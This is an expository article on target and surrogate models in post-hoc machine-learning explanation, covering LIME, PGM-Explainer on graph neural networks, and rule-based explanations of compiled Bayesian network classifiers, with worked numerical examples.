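# Target and surrogate models in post-hoc explanation, and how context assigns the roles

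## What target and surrogate mean

Post-hoc explanation means explaining a machine-learning model after it has been trained, without changing it. People often do this by building a simpler model that gives nearly the same outputs and using it to explain the original. The model being explained is called the target model, and the simpler model that stands in for it is called the surrogate model. These names describe a model's role in a particular explanation, and the same kind of model can take either role.

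Bayesian networks, which represent the probabilities of related events with a graph and a set of tables, have served as both surrogate and target. *PGM-Explainer* (Vu and Thai, 2020) explains the predictions of graph neural networks (neural networks whose inputs are graphs, such as citation networks) by building a small Bayesian network as a surrogate that approximates each prediction. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018), the target is a Bayesian network that sorts cases into yes and no, and its decisions are explained with short rules naming the inputs that suffice for them.

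### A Bayesian network with two variables

Each node of a Bayesian network is a variable, and arrows run from variables to those that depend on them directly, never forming a loop. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Multiplying the matching entries, one from each table, gives the probability of one combination of values for all the variables. The probabilities of all such combinations make up the joint probability distribution.

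Shih and colleagues use an invented classifier for university admissions as one of their examples. Two of its variables, admission and grades, are enough to show the arithmetic. The probability of admission is 0.30. An arrow runs from admission to grades, and 97% of admitted applicants have good grades, compared with 11% of rejected ones. These three numbers determine the probability of each of the four combinations of admission and grades.

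| | Good grades | Weak grades |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 0.30 × 0.97 = 0.291 | 0.30 × 0.03 = 0.009 |
| Rejected | 0.70 × 0.11 = 0.077 | 0.70 × 0.89 = 0.623 |

The network can also be used to infer admission from grades, against the direction of its arrow. For an applicant with good grades, the probability of admission is 0.291 / (0.291 + 0.077), or about 0.79. With weak grades, it is about 0.014. Adding a threshold, here 0.50, turns these probabilities into yes/no decisions and makes the network a classifier. The full version has four features besides the admission variable, which makes 32 combinations, and nine numbers determine all their probabilities.

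### Opaque to whom

A model here is a function that takes an input (an application, an image, a patient's record) and returns an output (a decision, a label, a probability). The target model is f and the surrogate is g. People usually build g because f is opaque, meaning that the person who wants the explanation cannot follow how f gets from input to output. Having all of f's parameters does not help much if there are millions of them.

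Opacity is therefore relative to a person. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, in which a process is opaque *to someone* when their nature makes it impossible for them to know all the elements of the process that matter. This definition is stricter than everyday use, which also counts the many models that are merely too tedious to follow.

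A Bayesian network can be either a target or a surrogate. Termine, Primiero and D'Asaro, in *Modelling accuracy and trustworthiness of explaining agents*, list Bayesian networks with deep neural networks as systems that are hard to interpret even though the structure of their algorithms is public. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, think that machine-learning practitioners may be able to read small Bayesian networks, while lay people may be more comfortable with a few weighted features. These judgements are compatible because the first is about Bayesian networks in general and the second is about small ones read by practitioners. A network that serves as a surrogate for one audience may need a surrogate of its own for another.

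### How to fit a surrogate

The procedure is much the same whatever kind of model g is:

1. Choose a set of inputs.
2. Run f on each of them and record its outputs.
3. Fit g, a model of some readable kind, to those pairs of inputs and outputs.
4. Read the explanation off g: the weights of a linear model, the branches of a decision tree, the arrows and tables of a Bayesian network.

Nothing in these steps requires a look inside f. It is enough to be able to run it.

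Step 3 does not use the true labels. In the notation of *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021), f learns from data (X, y), where y holds the true labels, and the surrogate g learns from (Xₛ, f(Xₛ)), where f's outputs serve as the labels. The inputs Xₛ may be the original ones or new ones. Fitting g to y instead would produce a second model for the same task as f, and it would carry no information about f's mistakes.

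Explanations are often meant to reveal those mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and classified 94% of the test posts correctly. Their surrogate showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, an accident of how the posts had been collected. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time. A surrogate trained to distinguish the two subjects correctly, rather than to imitate the classifier, would not have revealed this flaw.

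Step 1 determines whether g is global or local. A global surrogate is meant to match f on all inputs, while a local one is meant to match it only near a single input x. Local surrogates are used because a simple g usually cannot match a complicated f everywhere, but may match it well near x, just as a straight line may fit a short stretch of a winding boundary.

The size of that stretch can reverse the explanation. Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then fitted logistic regressions to its outputs inside four circles of different sizes around one fixed point. The first feature had a positive weight in the largest circle and a negative weight in the smaller ones. Both signs can be correct, because a feature may raise the output across the wide region but lower it close to x. A local explanation is therefore incomplete without the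 size of the region it covers. How the neighbourhood is drawn also matters. A companion paper, *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021), used two popular local methods at their default settings to explain one prediction by a random forest (a model that pools the votes of many decision trees). The two explanations conflicted. The paper criticises the field for designing solutions before stating which question an explanation of a prediction should answer. Its example supports this criticism, because neither method gives a practitioner a basis for choosing between the two results.

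### The LIME objective

One of those two methods was LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced. It states the local version of the recipe as a minimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the input whose prediction needs explaining, and ξ(x) is the explanation, which is itself a model. The remaining terms are these:

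- G is the family of candidate surrogates, for example all linear models or all decision trees.
- πₓ measures closeness to x. It gives a high weight to inputs like x and a low weight to distant ones.
- L(f, g, πₓ) measures how badly g reproduces f's outputs, with errors near x counting for more.
- Ω(g) measures how complicated g is: the depth of a tree, say, or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model.

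"Argmin" means the g that makes the sum smallest. Without Ω, the best g would be the most intricate one available, and if G contained f, the best g would be f, which is perfectly faithful but as opaque as before. Without L, the best g would be an empty model. G and Ω both keep g readable, G by excluding whole kinds of model and Ω by excluding bulky models of the kind that remains.

For text, the method works on a list z′ of ones and zeros that records which words of the document are present. It deletes words at random to make many variants z of the document, runs f on each, and fits a linear g with the loss

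L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

D is a distance between the variant and the original, and σ sets how fast the weight falls as D grows. Ω caps g at K words, since it is zero up to that limit and infinite beyond it.

Each of these choices affects the outcome, even those that look like technical details. *Explainers in the Wild* (Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez, 2021) compared explanations of clean photographs with explanations of blurred, noisy or otherwise distorted copies, using only pairs for which the target network's top two classes were the same. With the target unchanged, replacing the usual distance D with measures modelled on human vision shrank the average gap between the two explanations by more than a third, although the gap varied a great deal from image to image.

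### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is how often, or how closely, g's outputs match f's outputs. Accuracy is how often a model's outputs match the true answers. Suppose f is right on 90 of 100 yes/no cases, and g agrees with f on 95. Then g is right on between 85 and 95 cases, depending on how many of the 5 disagreements are cases f got wrong.

The two models differ on five cases, and since there are only two possible answers, exactly one model is right on each. If f is right on k of the five, g is right on 95 − 2k cases overall, compared with 90 for f. With a fidelity of 95%, g's accuracy can therefore range from 85%, when f is right on all five, to 95%, when f is wrong on all five. This means g can be more accurate than the model it stands in for.

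But the version of g with 95 right answers and the version with 85 are equally good surrogates by this measure, because each disagrees with f on five cases. A surrogate with perfect fidelity would get 90 cases right and repeat all ten of f's errors.

Fidelity is limited because it compares only outputs. Suppose that in a data set, every applicant with good grades passed the entrance exam and every applicant with weak grades failed it. A surrogate that uses only exam results will then always agree with a target that uses only grades. They will disagree on the first applicant who has good grades but failed the exam, or who has weak grades but passed. Termine and colleagues therefore regard fidelity as useful for assessing observable behaviour but less suited to checking a system's abstract properties. Páez accepts that the surrogates he studies help users understand which outputs go with which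 inputs, but not the algorithm that connects them.

The literature does not consistently distinguish "fidelity" from "accuracy". Poyiadzi and colleagues use both words for agreement with the black box f, so a surrogate with "accuracy 0.92" in their paper matches f on 92% of the inputs and may be correct more or less often than that. In the logic that Termine and colleagues construct, "accuracy" instead concerns the states that two systems can reach.

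### Other names for the same roles

The roles have many names. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021), which merges the terms of more than 50 earlier surveys, uses "explanandum" for what needs explaining, "explanator" for the component that explains, and "explainee" for whoever receives the explanation.

| The model explained | What explains it | Where the terms occur |
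|---|---|---|
| explanandum | explanator | Schwalbe and Finzel |
| target-system | explanans | Termine and colleagues |
| black box | surrogate | Poyiadzi and colleagues |
| teacher | student | work on model distillation |
| original model | proxy, interpretative model, approximate model, metamodel | Páez, on rival usage |
| base model | helper model | looser usage |

These pairs are not exact synonyms. Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher, often only to save memory and computing time, and the student can be as unreadable as the teacher. Páez mentions a deep neural network that its developers compressed into a shallower one, which was still a black box. Engineers also use "surrogate" for a fast emulator of a slow simulation, whether or not anybody can read the emulator.

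"Target" is easier to misread, because in machine learning it commonly means the value that a model has to predict. This sense also appears in descriptions of how to build a surrogate. In the pseudocode for LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues label f(z) the "target", because g has to predict f's outputs, and Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez likewise call those outputs "regression targets". Vu and Thai use "target prediction" for the one output being explained, such as the label of a single node in a graph.

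Philosophers of science use "target" in yet another sense, for the part of the world that a model represents. Páez bases his argument on a contrast between simple scientific models and surrogates. A simple model of an ecosystem has the same target as a detailed one, the ecosystem, whereas a surrogate's target is another model. If f is a classifier that detects pneumonia in X-rays, f represents lungs and its surrogate g represents f.

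### Explanations without a surrogate

Many post-hoc methods build no second model, so Termine and colleagues define post-hoc explanation too narrowly when they describe it as the building of transparent agents that emulate an opaque system. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as the extra income that would have got a loan application approved. Finding one may take many runs of the target f, but it requires no surrogate g. Grad-CAM also works without a surrogate, using an image classifier's own gradients to colour the regions of a picture that counted most towards a label.

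Some methods that use no surrogate g describe f as a whole. *Annexe 3*, guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), covers accumulated local effects plots, which divide the range of one input into intervals and add up how much f's output changes across each. The user still has to choose the number of intervals. Too many make the estimates unstable, and with too few the curve no longer reflects the complexity of f. All these methods have a target but no surrogate, so "target" is the broader notion.

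Shih and colleagues' explanation of a Bayesian network is a borderline case of using a surrogate. They translate the network into a decision diagram, a chart of questions that one follows to a yes or no, and derive their rules from the diagram. The diagram is a separate object that replaces the network while they work out the rules, but they don't fit it to a sample of outputs. The translation guarantees the same decision as the network on every possible input, so the diagram's fidelity on decisions is 100% by construction, though it omits the probabilities behind those decisions.

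## A Bayesian network as the surrogate for a neural network

A graph neural network computes its output for a node from the features of that node and its neighbours, reaching one step further into the graph with each layer. A linear surrogate, which adds up a separate contribution from each node, misses cases where one node matters only because of the state of another. Vu and Thai designed PGM-Explainer in 2020 to cover such cases, using a Bayesian network, a type of probabilistic graphical model (PGM), as the surrogate. This network has at most M variables, a limit set in advance, and one of them represents the prediction being explained.

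The paper's running example is an artificial graph with a 300-node base, 80 attached motifs of five nodes each, and some random edges. The target predicts each node's role, which the paper shows as a colour. For a node E in one of the motifs, PGM-Explainer produced a Bayesian network containing all five nodes of that motif. In this network, the probability that the target labels E "purple" was 47.2% with nothing known about E's neighbourhood, and 65.8% once the state of node A was known.

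### From altered graphs to a Bayesian network

The method first makes many altered copies of the input graph. In each copy, it replaces each node's features, with probability p, with the average features of all nodes. It then runs the target on the copy and records, for each node, whether it replaced the features and whether the target's prediction changed significantly. If the target has L layers, only nodes within L steps of E can influence the prediction for E, so the method ignores the rest. For a target that labels whole graphs, the method records only the replacement for each node and uses a separate variable to record whether the graph's label changed. Vu and Thai used between 400 and 4,000 altered copies, depending on the data set.

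A neighbourhood may still contain thousands of nodes, too many for a search over possible networks. Ideally the method would keep only the Markov blanket of the prediction, the smallest set of variables that makes all the others uninformative about it. Finding the blanket exactly takes conditional tests, and conditioning on m yes/no variables multiplies the number of tests by 2ᵐ. PGM-Explainer uses only pairwise tests. It keeps every variable that depends on the prediction t, and every variable that depends on one of those:

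U(t) = union of S(v) over all v in S(t), where S(v) is the set of variables that depend on v.

Vu and Thai prove that U(t) contains the whole Markov blanket if the data have a perfect map, meaning a Bayesian network that implies exactly the independences in the data. They acknowledge that some distributions have no perfect map.

The probability p of replacing a node's features can affect which nodes are selected, even when the target stays the same. Suppose a target labels a graph by whether nodes A and B have equal features, and in the original graph they do. Replacing one node's features with the average makes the two differ and changes the label, while replacing both keeps them equal and leaves the label unchanged. If p is 0.5, the label changes in half of the copies where A was replaced and in half of those where it was not, and the same holds for B. Pairwise tests therefore find no dependence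 and drop both nodes, although together they fully determine the output. If p is 0.3, the label changes in 70% of the copies where A was replaced and 30% of the others, so the tests keep both nodes.

The method then ranks the variables in U(t) by how strongly they depend on the prediction and keeps only the top M. This cut can remove members of the Markov blanket even when a perfect map exists.

The last step is to learn the arrows and tables from the recorded data D. PGM-Explainer looks for the Bayesian network B with the highest BIC score (Bayesian information criterion):

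score(B) = log-likelihood of D under B − (log n / 2) × number of free parameters in B

Here n is the number of altered copies. The first term measures fit, and the second is a penalty for size. With 800 copies, an extra parameter improves the score only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 3.3. Checking every possible network would take too long, so the method improves a network step by step, making small changes to the arrows. A user can then read conditional probabilities off the finished network.

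### What the 2020 experiments measured

Vu and Thai compared PGM-Explainer with GNNExplainer, which searches for a small part of the graph that preserves the prediction, and with their own adaptation of SHAP, which divides a prediction into additive contributions. On six synthetic data sets, each method had to return as many nodes as the motif contained, and its score was the share of those nodes that belonged to the motif. Vu and Thai also tested the methods on two networks of Bitcoin traders who rate one another's trustworthiness, Bitcoin-Alpha with 3,783 accounts and Bitcoin-OTC with 5,881. Nobody knew which accounts the target relied on, so they counted a returned account as wrong if it had not rated the trader in question or had rated that trader negatively. Where the table gives two figures for GNNExplainer, the first comes from its original paper and the second from Vu and Thai's rerun.

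| Data set | PGM-Explainer | SHAP | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic 1 | 0.965 | 0.947 | 0.925 / 0.729 |
| Synthetic 2 | 0.926 | 0.741 | 0.836 / 0.750 |
| Synthetic 3 | 0.885 | 0.872 | 0.741 |
| Synthetic 4 | 0.954 | 0.884 | 0.948 / 0.862 |
| Synthetic 5 | 0.878 | 0.641 | 0.875 / 0.842 |
| Synthetic 6 | 0.953 | 0.741 | 0.612 |
| Bitcoin-Alpha, top 3 accounts | 0.873 | 0.537 | 0.375 |
| Bitcoin-OTC, top 3 accounts | 0.833 | 0.607 | 0.385 |

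The sixth synthetic set is the most informative because Vu and Thai built it so that no single neighbour reveals a node's role. Nodes A, B and C each give little information about node E's role on their own, but together they determine it. PGM-Explainer's lead is large on this set, which supports the case against additive explanations. On the fourth and fifth sets, its lead over GNNExplainer's original figures is less than 0.01.

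In a third experiment, ten people rated explanations of 48 handwritten digits, which the target had received as graphs of small image regions. They gave PGM-Explainer higher scores than SHAP or a simple gradient method. Their ratings reflect which regions looked important to them, but the target may have used others.

The synthetic scores have a similar weakness, because the motif determines the true label but the target may not need the whole motif. Vu and Thai noticed that on some of these data sets the target could predict a node's role from part of the motif.

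All three experiments evaluate which nodes appear in the explanation. They do not compare the Bayesian network's probabilities with the target's behaviour or check its arrows, although the probabilities and arrows distinguish the method from its rivals. One conference reviewer of Vu and Thai's paper objected that there was "no verification of the induced dependencies". Another asked why Vu and Thai had chosen this way of altering the graph and what the alternatives were.

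### Probabilities and arrows that depend on the perturbations

The 47.2% in the running example estimates how often the target would label E "purple" across randomly altered graphs, not the target's confidence in its label. It therefore depends on how the graphs are altered. For example, if a target's prediction changes only when A and B are both replaced, the probability of a change is p², which is 25% if p is 0.5 and 1% if p is 0.1. Both figures are correct, but they describe the target only when the value of p is also given.

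The arrows are no safer as a guide to the target's mechanism. Vu and Thai offer a version of the method in which no arrow may leave the variable for the prediction, and they show both versions for a node C. The two networks contain the same five variables but connect them differently:

| Variable | Arrows into it without the restriction | Arrows into it with the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| A | from C and E | from B and E |
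| B | none | none |
| C | from B | from A, B and E |
| D | from B | from B |
| E | from D | from D |

The restriction reverses the arrow between A and C and adds two others, from B to A and from E to C. The target is the same in both cases, so the direction of the arrow between A and C cannot describe how the target computes. Vu and Thai prefer the restricted version for readers because all the variables in C's Markov blanket point to C. They warn that the simpler, unrestricted network, though faithful to the data, might mislead non-experts.

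That clarity requires more data. Each variable has two bits and therefore four possible values, so the first network needs 87 free parameters and the second needs 267. The second network's table for C has 64 rows, one for each combination of values of A, B and E. Four of the six synthetic sets each contain 800 altered copies, an average of 12.5 per row.

An arrow can also connect two nodes when neither affects the other. The variable for A includes the target's prediction for A, which the target never uses to compute its prediction for E. The two predictions may change together because A and E share a neighbour whose features were replaced. The rise from 47.2% to 65.8% therefore shows that A's state is evidence about E's label, but not how altering A would affect that label.

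Replacing features can also produce inputs unlike anything in the target's training data. If each atom in a molecule is coded with a one for its own element and zeros for the rest, replacing its features with the average gives an atom that is part carbon, part nitrogen and part oxygen. The surrogate then learns partly from the target's outputs for impossible molecules.

Recent work on evaluating explanations faces the same difficulty. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) took fixed rankings of edges from GNNExplainer and scored them under two kinds of removal, one that alters the graph's structure and one that acts on the messages passed along its edges. When measured by the target's output probability, the two scores differed clearly in nine of eleven settings, six in one direction and three in the other. The analysis was exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons,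 but the mixed directions suggest that no simple adjustment would reconcile the scores. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) uses removal-based scores only to compare methods under the same procedure, because altering graphs may shift the data away from the original distribution. PGM-Explainer is more exposed to this problem because it learns its surrogate entirely from data on altered graphs.

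### PGM-Explainer on molecules

*B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) introduced a more demanding test, a benchmark of 50,000 real molecules and seven tasks, such as detecting a boron atom or counting rings. Explicit structural rules determine the labels, so the atoms that matter are known. The main target was a graph isomorphism network, a type of graph neural network, which did well on most of the tasks. To check that the network used the right atoms, Proszewska and colleagues replaced those atoms with carbon. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 99.8 to 0 for boron, but only from 94.0 to 39.6 for the hardest patterns. The network may therefore have also used other clues for those patterns.

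They scored explanations on two measures. The first, for molecules without the pattern, was how often an explainer singled out no atom. The second, for molecules with the pattern, was how reliably the explainer ranked the pattern's atoms above the others, where 0.5 is chance. An explainer that always gave every atom the same score would get 1.0 on the first measure and 0.5 on the second.

| Explainer | Pattern absent | Pattern present |
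|---|---|---|
| PGM-Explainer | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| SubgraphX (searches for influential subgraphs) | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Deconvolution (gradient-based) | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Guided backpropagation (gradient-based) | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| DnX (simpler graph network as surrogate) | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| FastDnX (faster version of DnX) | 0.12 | 0.69 |

PGM-Explainer scored best of the tested methods when the pattern was absent. Its dependence tests may explain this, since they should find nothing if no replacement changes the prediction. It was weaker than the gradient-based methods at locating a pattern that was present, and its results varied considerably between tasks.

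These results are good for a method from 2020, but they only measure how well it ranks atoms. The benchmark does not test the Bayesian network's arrows or probabilities, so it does not resolve the reviewer's objection. Proszewska and colleagues even class PGM-Explainer as "graph-specific" and reserve "surrogate" for DnX and FastDnX, which train a simpler graph neural network to imitate the target. Those two methods score poorly, so using a surrogate does not guarantee a good explanation.

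In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues ran a larger comparison of eight explainers, which did not include PGM-Explainer. No explainer was best in every case, but simple gradient-based methods did best overall. Nerini and colleagues attribute the weaker results of GNNExplainer and a similar method to noise from random perturbations, a problem that PGM-Explainer would share.

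### Variables from inside the target

Schramm, Wehner and Schmid (2024), in *Comprehensible Artificial Intelligence on Knowledge Graphs*, point out that explainers which map a black box's inputs to its outputs leave its inner processing hidden. Two years before PGM-Explainer, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, tried to build a surrogate that also represented that processing. Their targets were convolutional neural networks, which classify images by passing them through layers of filters. Such a network is already a causal model with neurons as its variables, but explaining it neuron by neuron would mean little to a user. Harradon and colleagues therefore looked for larger variables that people might recognise, such as a head or a person's outline.

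They inserted autoencoders, small networks that compress data and then rebuild it, at three or four points in the target. Each one turned a layer's activations into a set of "concept images" that show where in the picture a feature occurs. Let a be the activations, c the compression, d the rebuilding and r the rest of the target. The training loss was

L = λ₁ |d(c(a)) − a| + λ₂ KL(r(a) ‖ r(d(c(a)))) + λ₃ L_int

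The first term measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the originals. The second measures how much the target's output probabilities change when the rebuilt activations replace the originals, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The third favours sparse and smooth concept images. Harradon and colleagues gave the second term far more weight than the first, so the activations could change somewhat as long as the classification did not.

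To collect data for the Bayesian network, they ran many images through the target and set each concept image to zero with probability 0.1. They then averaged each concept image and sorted the averages into two bins, so each concept became a variable with two values. They drew arrows from every concept in one layer to every concept in the next, so the arrows follow the flow of the target's computation, unlike those in PGM-Explainer. Because every concept is connected to all those in the next layer, the information about which concepts matter is in the network's probability tables.

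Such a network can be used to compute the effects of interventions, written do(x). Setting a variable by intervention removes the arrows that lead into it and leaves the other variables' tables unchanged. In the admissions example from the previous section, conditioning on good grades raises the probability of admission from 0.30 to 0.79. But if the arrow from admission to grades is read as causal, setting the grades to "good" removes that arrow, and the probability stays at 0.30.

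Harradon and colleagues define the effect of setting a concept to a value as the probability of an output after the intervention minus its probability without the intervention. Suppose a concept is present in half of all images, and the target outputs "pedestrian" with probability 0.9 when the concept is switched on and 0.5 when it is switched off. If nothing else influences both the concept and the output, the probability without intervention is 0.7, so the two effects are +0.2 and −0.2. The *expected* causal effect averages them, weighting each by the probability of its concept value given the evidence. It is +0.2 for an image known to contain the concept and zero when there is no evidence, because the two effects then cancel out.

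In a pedestrian detector, a concept image that seemed to pick out a person's outline had an expected effect of 0.097 across the data set, and 0.13 on one photograph. Another that seemed to pick out feet had an effect of only 0.0007. A surrogate fitted to inputs and outputs can estimate what happens when the feet are missing from a photograph. The Bayesian network also lets a user ask what happens when the photograph stays the same but the target's internal representation of feet is switched off.

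The quality of the answer depends on the concepts. Harradon and colleagues named the concepts by looking at images with similar activations, and more than one concept image might respond to feet. Averaging discards the position of a feature, so a head at the top of the picture counts the same as one at the bottom. Changing neurons directly could produce states that no image would cause. The researchers expected the autoencoders to keep altered activations realistic, but they did not test this. They also did not report how well the Bayesian network predicted the effects of new interventions on the target. They called the work an early investigation.

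Later researchers also used causal graphs but built them differently. Tracer, the method in *Neural Networks Decoded* (2024), changes input features and follows the effects through the network's activations to build a high-level causal map. Ahmad (2024), in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, also infers explanatory graphs by causal analysis, and contrasts this with earlier work that fitted a graphical model to the activations of neighbouring layers.

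*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea to explanations in general. It treats an explanation as a surrogate that predicts the answers to a chosen set of questions about the target, possibly including questions about interventions on the target's components. On this view, PGM-Explainer's ranking of atoms and its conditional probabilities are answers to different questions, and good results for the ranking are not evidence that the probabilities are right.

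## A Bayesian network as the target, explained by rules

The tables of a small Bayesian network are easy to read, but they do not show how several pieces of evidence combine. Renooij's *Surfing the waves of explanation* uses a medical network with six yes/no variables and thirteen numbers, in which metastatic cancer makes both a brain tumour and raised blood calcium more likely, and either of these can lead to a coma. The probability of a tumour is 8% before any evidence. Raised calcium increases it to 12.5%, because cancer is then more likely. For a patient in a coma, the probability is 21.3%, and raised calcium lowers it to 12.5%, because the calcium already accounts for the coma.

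The same test result can count for a tumour in one patient and against it in another, but none of the thirteen numbers shows this. Finding it out requires summing over all combinations of the unobserved variables, and each additional yes/no variable doubles the number of combinations. Butz, Hommersom and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Usefulness of Counterfactual Explanations from Bayesian Networks*, describe such networks as hard to interpret, especially when their structure is complex. *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022) calls the computation of the most probable conclusion a black box for the user. Termine and colleagues, who group Bayesian networks with deep neural networks, use the milder label "opaque but comprehensible". Renooij warns that the arrows can also mislead, because networks with different arrows may represent the same joint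 distribution.

Shih and colleagues explain a Bayesian network's decisions with a logical formula instead of the graph, because a formula can express exactly which combinations of features produce a positive decision.

### A classifier with three findings

A naive Bayes classifier is a Bayesian network whose arrows all run from the class variable to the features. Such a classifier could decide whether a patient has a disease from three yes/no findings, x₁, x₂ and x₃. The odds of disease, meaning the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease, start at 1. The findings multiply the odds by 4, 3 and 2 when present, and by 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2 when absent. For example, x₁ would have these factors if 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of the others had this finding. The classifier predicts disease if the final odds exceed 1.

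| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Odds | Probability of disease | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | present | 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 | 96% | yes |
| present | present | absent | 4 × 3 × 1/2 = 6 | 86% | yes |
| present | absent | present | 4 × 1/3 × 2 = 2.67 | 73% | yes |
| absent | present | present | 1/4 × 3 × 2 = 1.5 | 60% | yes |
| present | absent | absent | 4 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.67 | 40% | no |
| absent | present | absent | 1/4 × 3 × 1/2 = 0.38 | 27% | no |
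| absent | absent | present | 1/4 × 1/3 × 2 = 0.17 | 14% | no |
| absent | absent | absent | 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.04 | 4% | no |

The answer is yes exactly when at least two of the three findings are present, so three rules cover every yes: x₁ and x₂, x₁ and x₃, or x₂ and x₃. Even the weakest pair, x₂ and x₃, gives odds of 1.5 when x₁ is absent. The strongest single finding, x₁, is not enough when the other two are absent, because the odds are then 0.67.

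Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, call each of these pairs a sufficient reason, meaning a set of input values that fixes the decision regardless of the other inputs but no longer does so if any value is removed. Shih and colleagues had called it a PI-explanation, after the "prime implicants" of logic. A patient with all three findings has three sufficient reasons for a yes, while a patient with only x₁ and x₂ has one. Each sufficient reason for a no consists of two absent findings.

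The rules omit the network's probabilities. Odds of 24 and odds of 1.5 both produce a yes, though the first means a 96% chance of disease and the second a 60% chance. The rules also treat the findings as interchangeable, although x₁ affects the odds more than x₃ does. A different network, in which every finding multiplied the odds by 3 or 1/3, would have the same three rules.

The rules also depend on the threshold. If a yes required odds above 2, only the patient with odds of 1.5 would get a different answer, but the rules would become "x₁ and at least one of the others", even though the network's tables would be unchanged. The target of the rules is therefore the network together with its threshold. A doctor who wants to know why the probability is 60% needs another explanation.

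### Compiling the network into a decision diagram

Eight inputs fit in a table, but thirty yes/no findings would need more than a billion rows. The alternative is to compile the classifier, which means translating it into an ordered decision diagram that asks about the features in a fixed order. Chan and Darwiche, in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2003), developed the method for naive Bayes classifiers, and Shih and colleagues describe a simpler version:

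1. Choose an order for the features and start from the prior odds.
2. Branch on the next feature. Each branch has its own updated odds and leads to a smaller classifier over the remaining features.
3. Merge branches whose smaller classifiers agree on every remaining input.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every branch ends in yes or no.

In the three-finding example, the odds are 12 when x₁ and x₂ are both present. They stay above 1 whatever x₃ is, so this branch ends in yes. The odds are 1/12 when both are absent, and that branch ends in no. They are 4/3 when only x₁ is present and 3/4 when only x₂ is. In both cases the answer is yes if x₃ is present and no if it is absent, so the two branches merge into a single question about x₃. The diagram has four questions, whereas a full tree would have seven.

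Any odds above 1/2 and up to 2 would have led to the same merged question. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) calls such ranges equivalence intervals. In its example, the prior probability of the class can range from 0.684 to 0.970 without changing any decision. For the three-finding classifier, any prior between 40% and 60% gives the same eight answers. Merging makes the diagram small, but it also discards the probabilities, because it combines branches with different odds.

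For a naive Bayes classifier with n features of at most b values each, the number of nodes in the compiled graph grows no faster than b^(n/2), and the compilation time no faster than n·b^(n/2). A full table is much larger, with bⁿ rows, but for 100 yes/no features the bound on nodes is still about 10¹⁵. For latent-tree classifiers, which may have hidden variables between the class and the features, Shih and colleagues prove a bound of b^(3n/4). *Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2019) extends compilation to networks of any structure.

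They also prove that compilation is NP-hard even for naive Bayes, so a method that was fast on every classifier would also give fast solutions to many famous problems that have no known fast solution. The proof uses one of these problems, splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Each number a becomes a feature that multiplies the odds by 2ᵃ when present and divides them by 2ᵃ when absent. The prior odds are 1, and the classifier answers yes when the final odds are above 1. Reversing every feature of an input inverts its odds, so exactly half of all inputs get a yes unless some input has odds of exactly 1, which happens only if its present and absent features have equal sums. For example, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 can be split because 3 = 2 + 1, and the corresponding classifier answers yes on only three of its eight inputs. Counting the yes answers in a finished diagram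 is fast, so a fast way to build the diagram would solve the splitting problem quickly too.

These are worst cases, and real classifiers can be much easier. Shih and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier to tell Republicans from Democrats by 16 key votes in the US House of Representatives. It was right 91.0% of the time, and its diagram had 630 nodes, compared with 65,536 possible voting records.

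### Admissions and votes

The admissions classifier uses four features, which are work experience, a first application, a passed entrance exam and good grades. Its decisions reduce to three rules, which admit applicants with (1) experience and good grades, (2) experience, a first application and a passed exam, or (3) a first application, a passed exam and good grades. An applicant with all four features therefore has three sufficient reasons for admission, one with two features and two with three. The longer reasons still qualify because if any feature were removed from one, the rest would no longer guarantee admission. An applicant with experience and a first application but a failed exam and weak grades has only one sufficient reason for rejection, which is the combination of the failed exam and weak grades.

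Shih and colleagues also define a minimum-cardinality explanation. For a yes decision, it keeps the fewest positive features that still give a yes when the other positive features are switched to negative. For the applicant with all four features, it keeps experience and good grades, which are also the shortest sufficient reason. The two explanations always agree for a monotone classifier, in which adding a positive feature never turns a yes into a no.

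The votes classifier is not monotone, and its minimum-cardinality explanations can differ from its sufficient reasons. One Republican cast seven yes votes. Three of them, on freezing physicians' fees, aid to El Salvador and crime, were enough for the classifier to label him a Republican if all his other votes were no. These three votes look decisive only because the minimum-cardinality explanation takes the other thirteen to be no. The shortest sufficient reasons for the label fix nine votes, and one of these reasons consists of four yes votes and five no votes.

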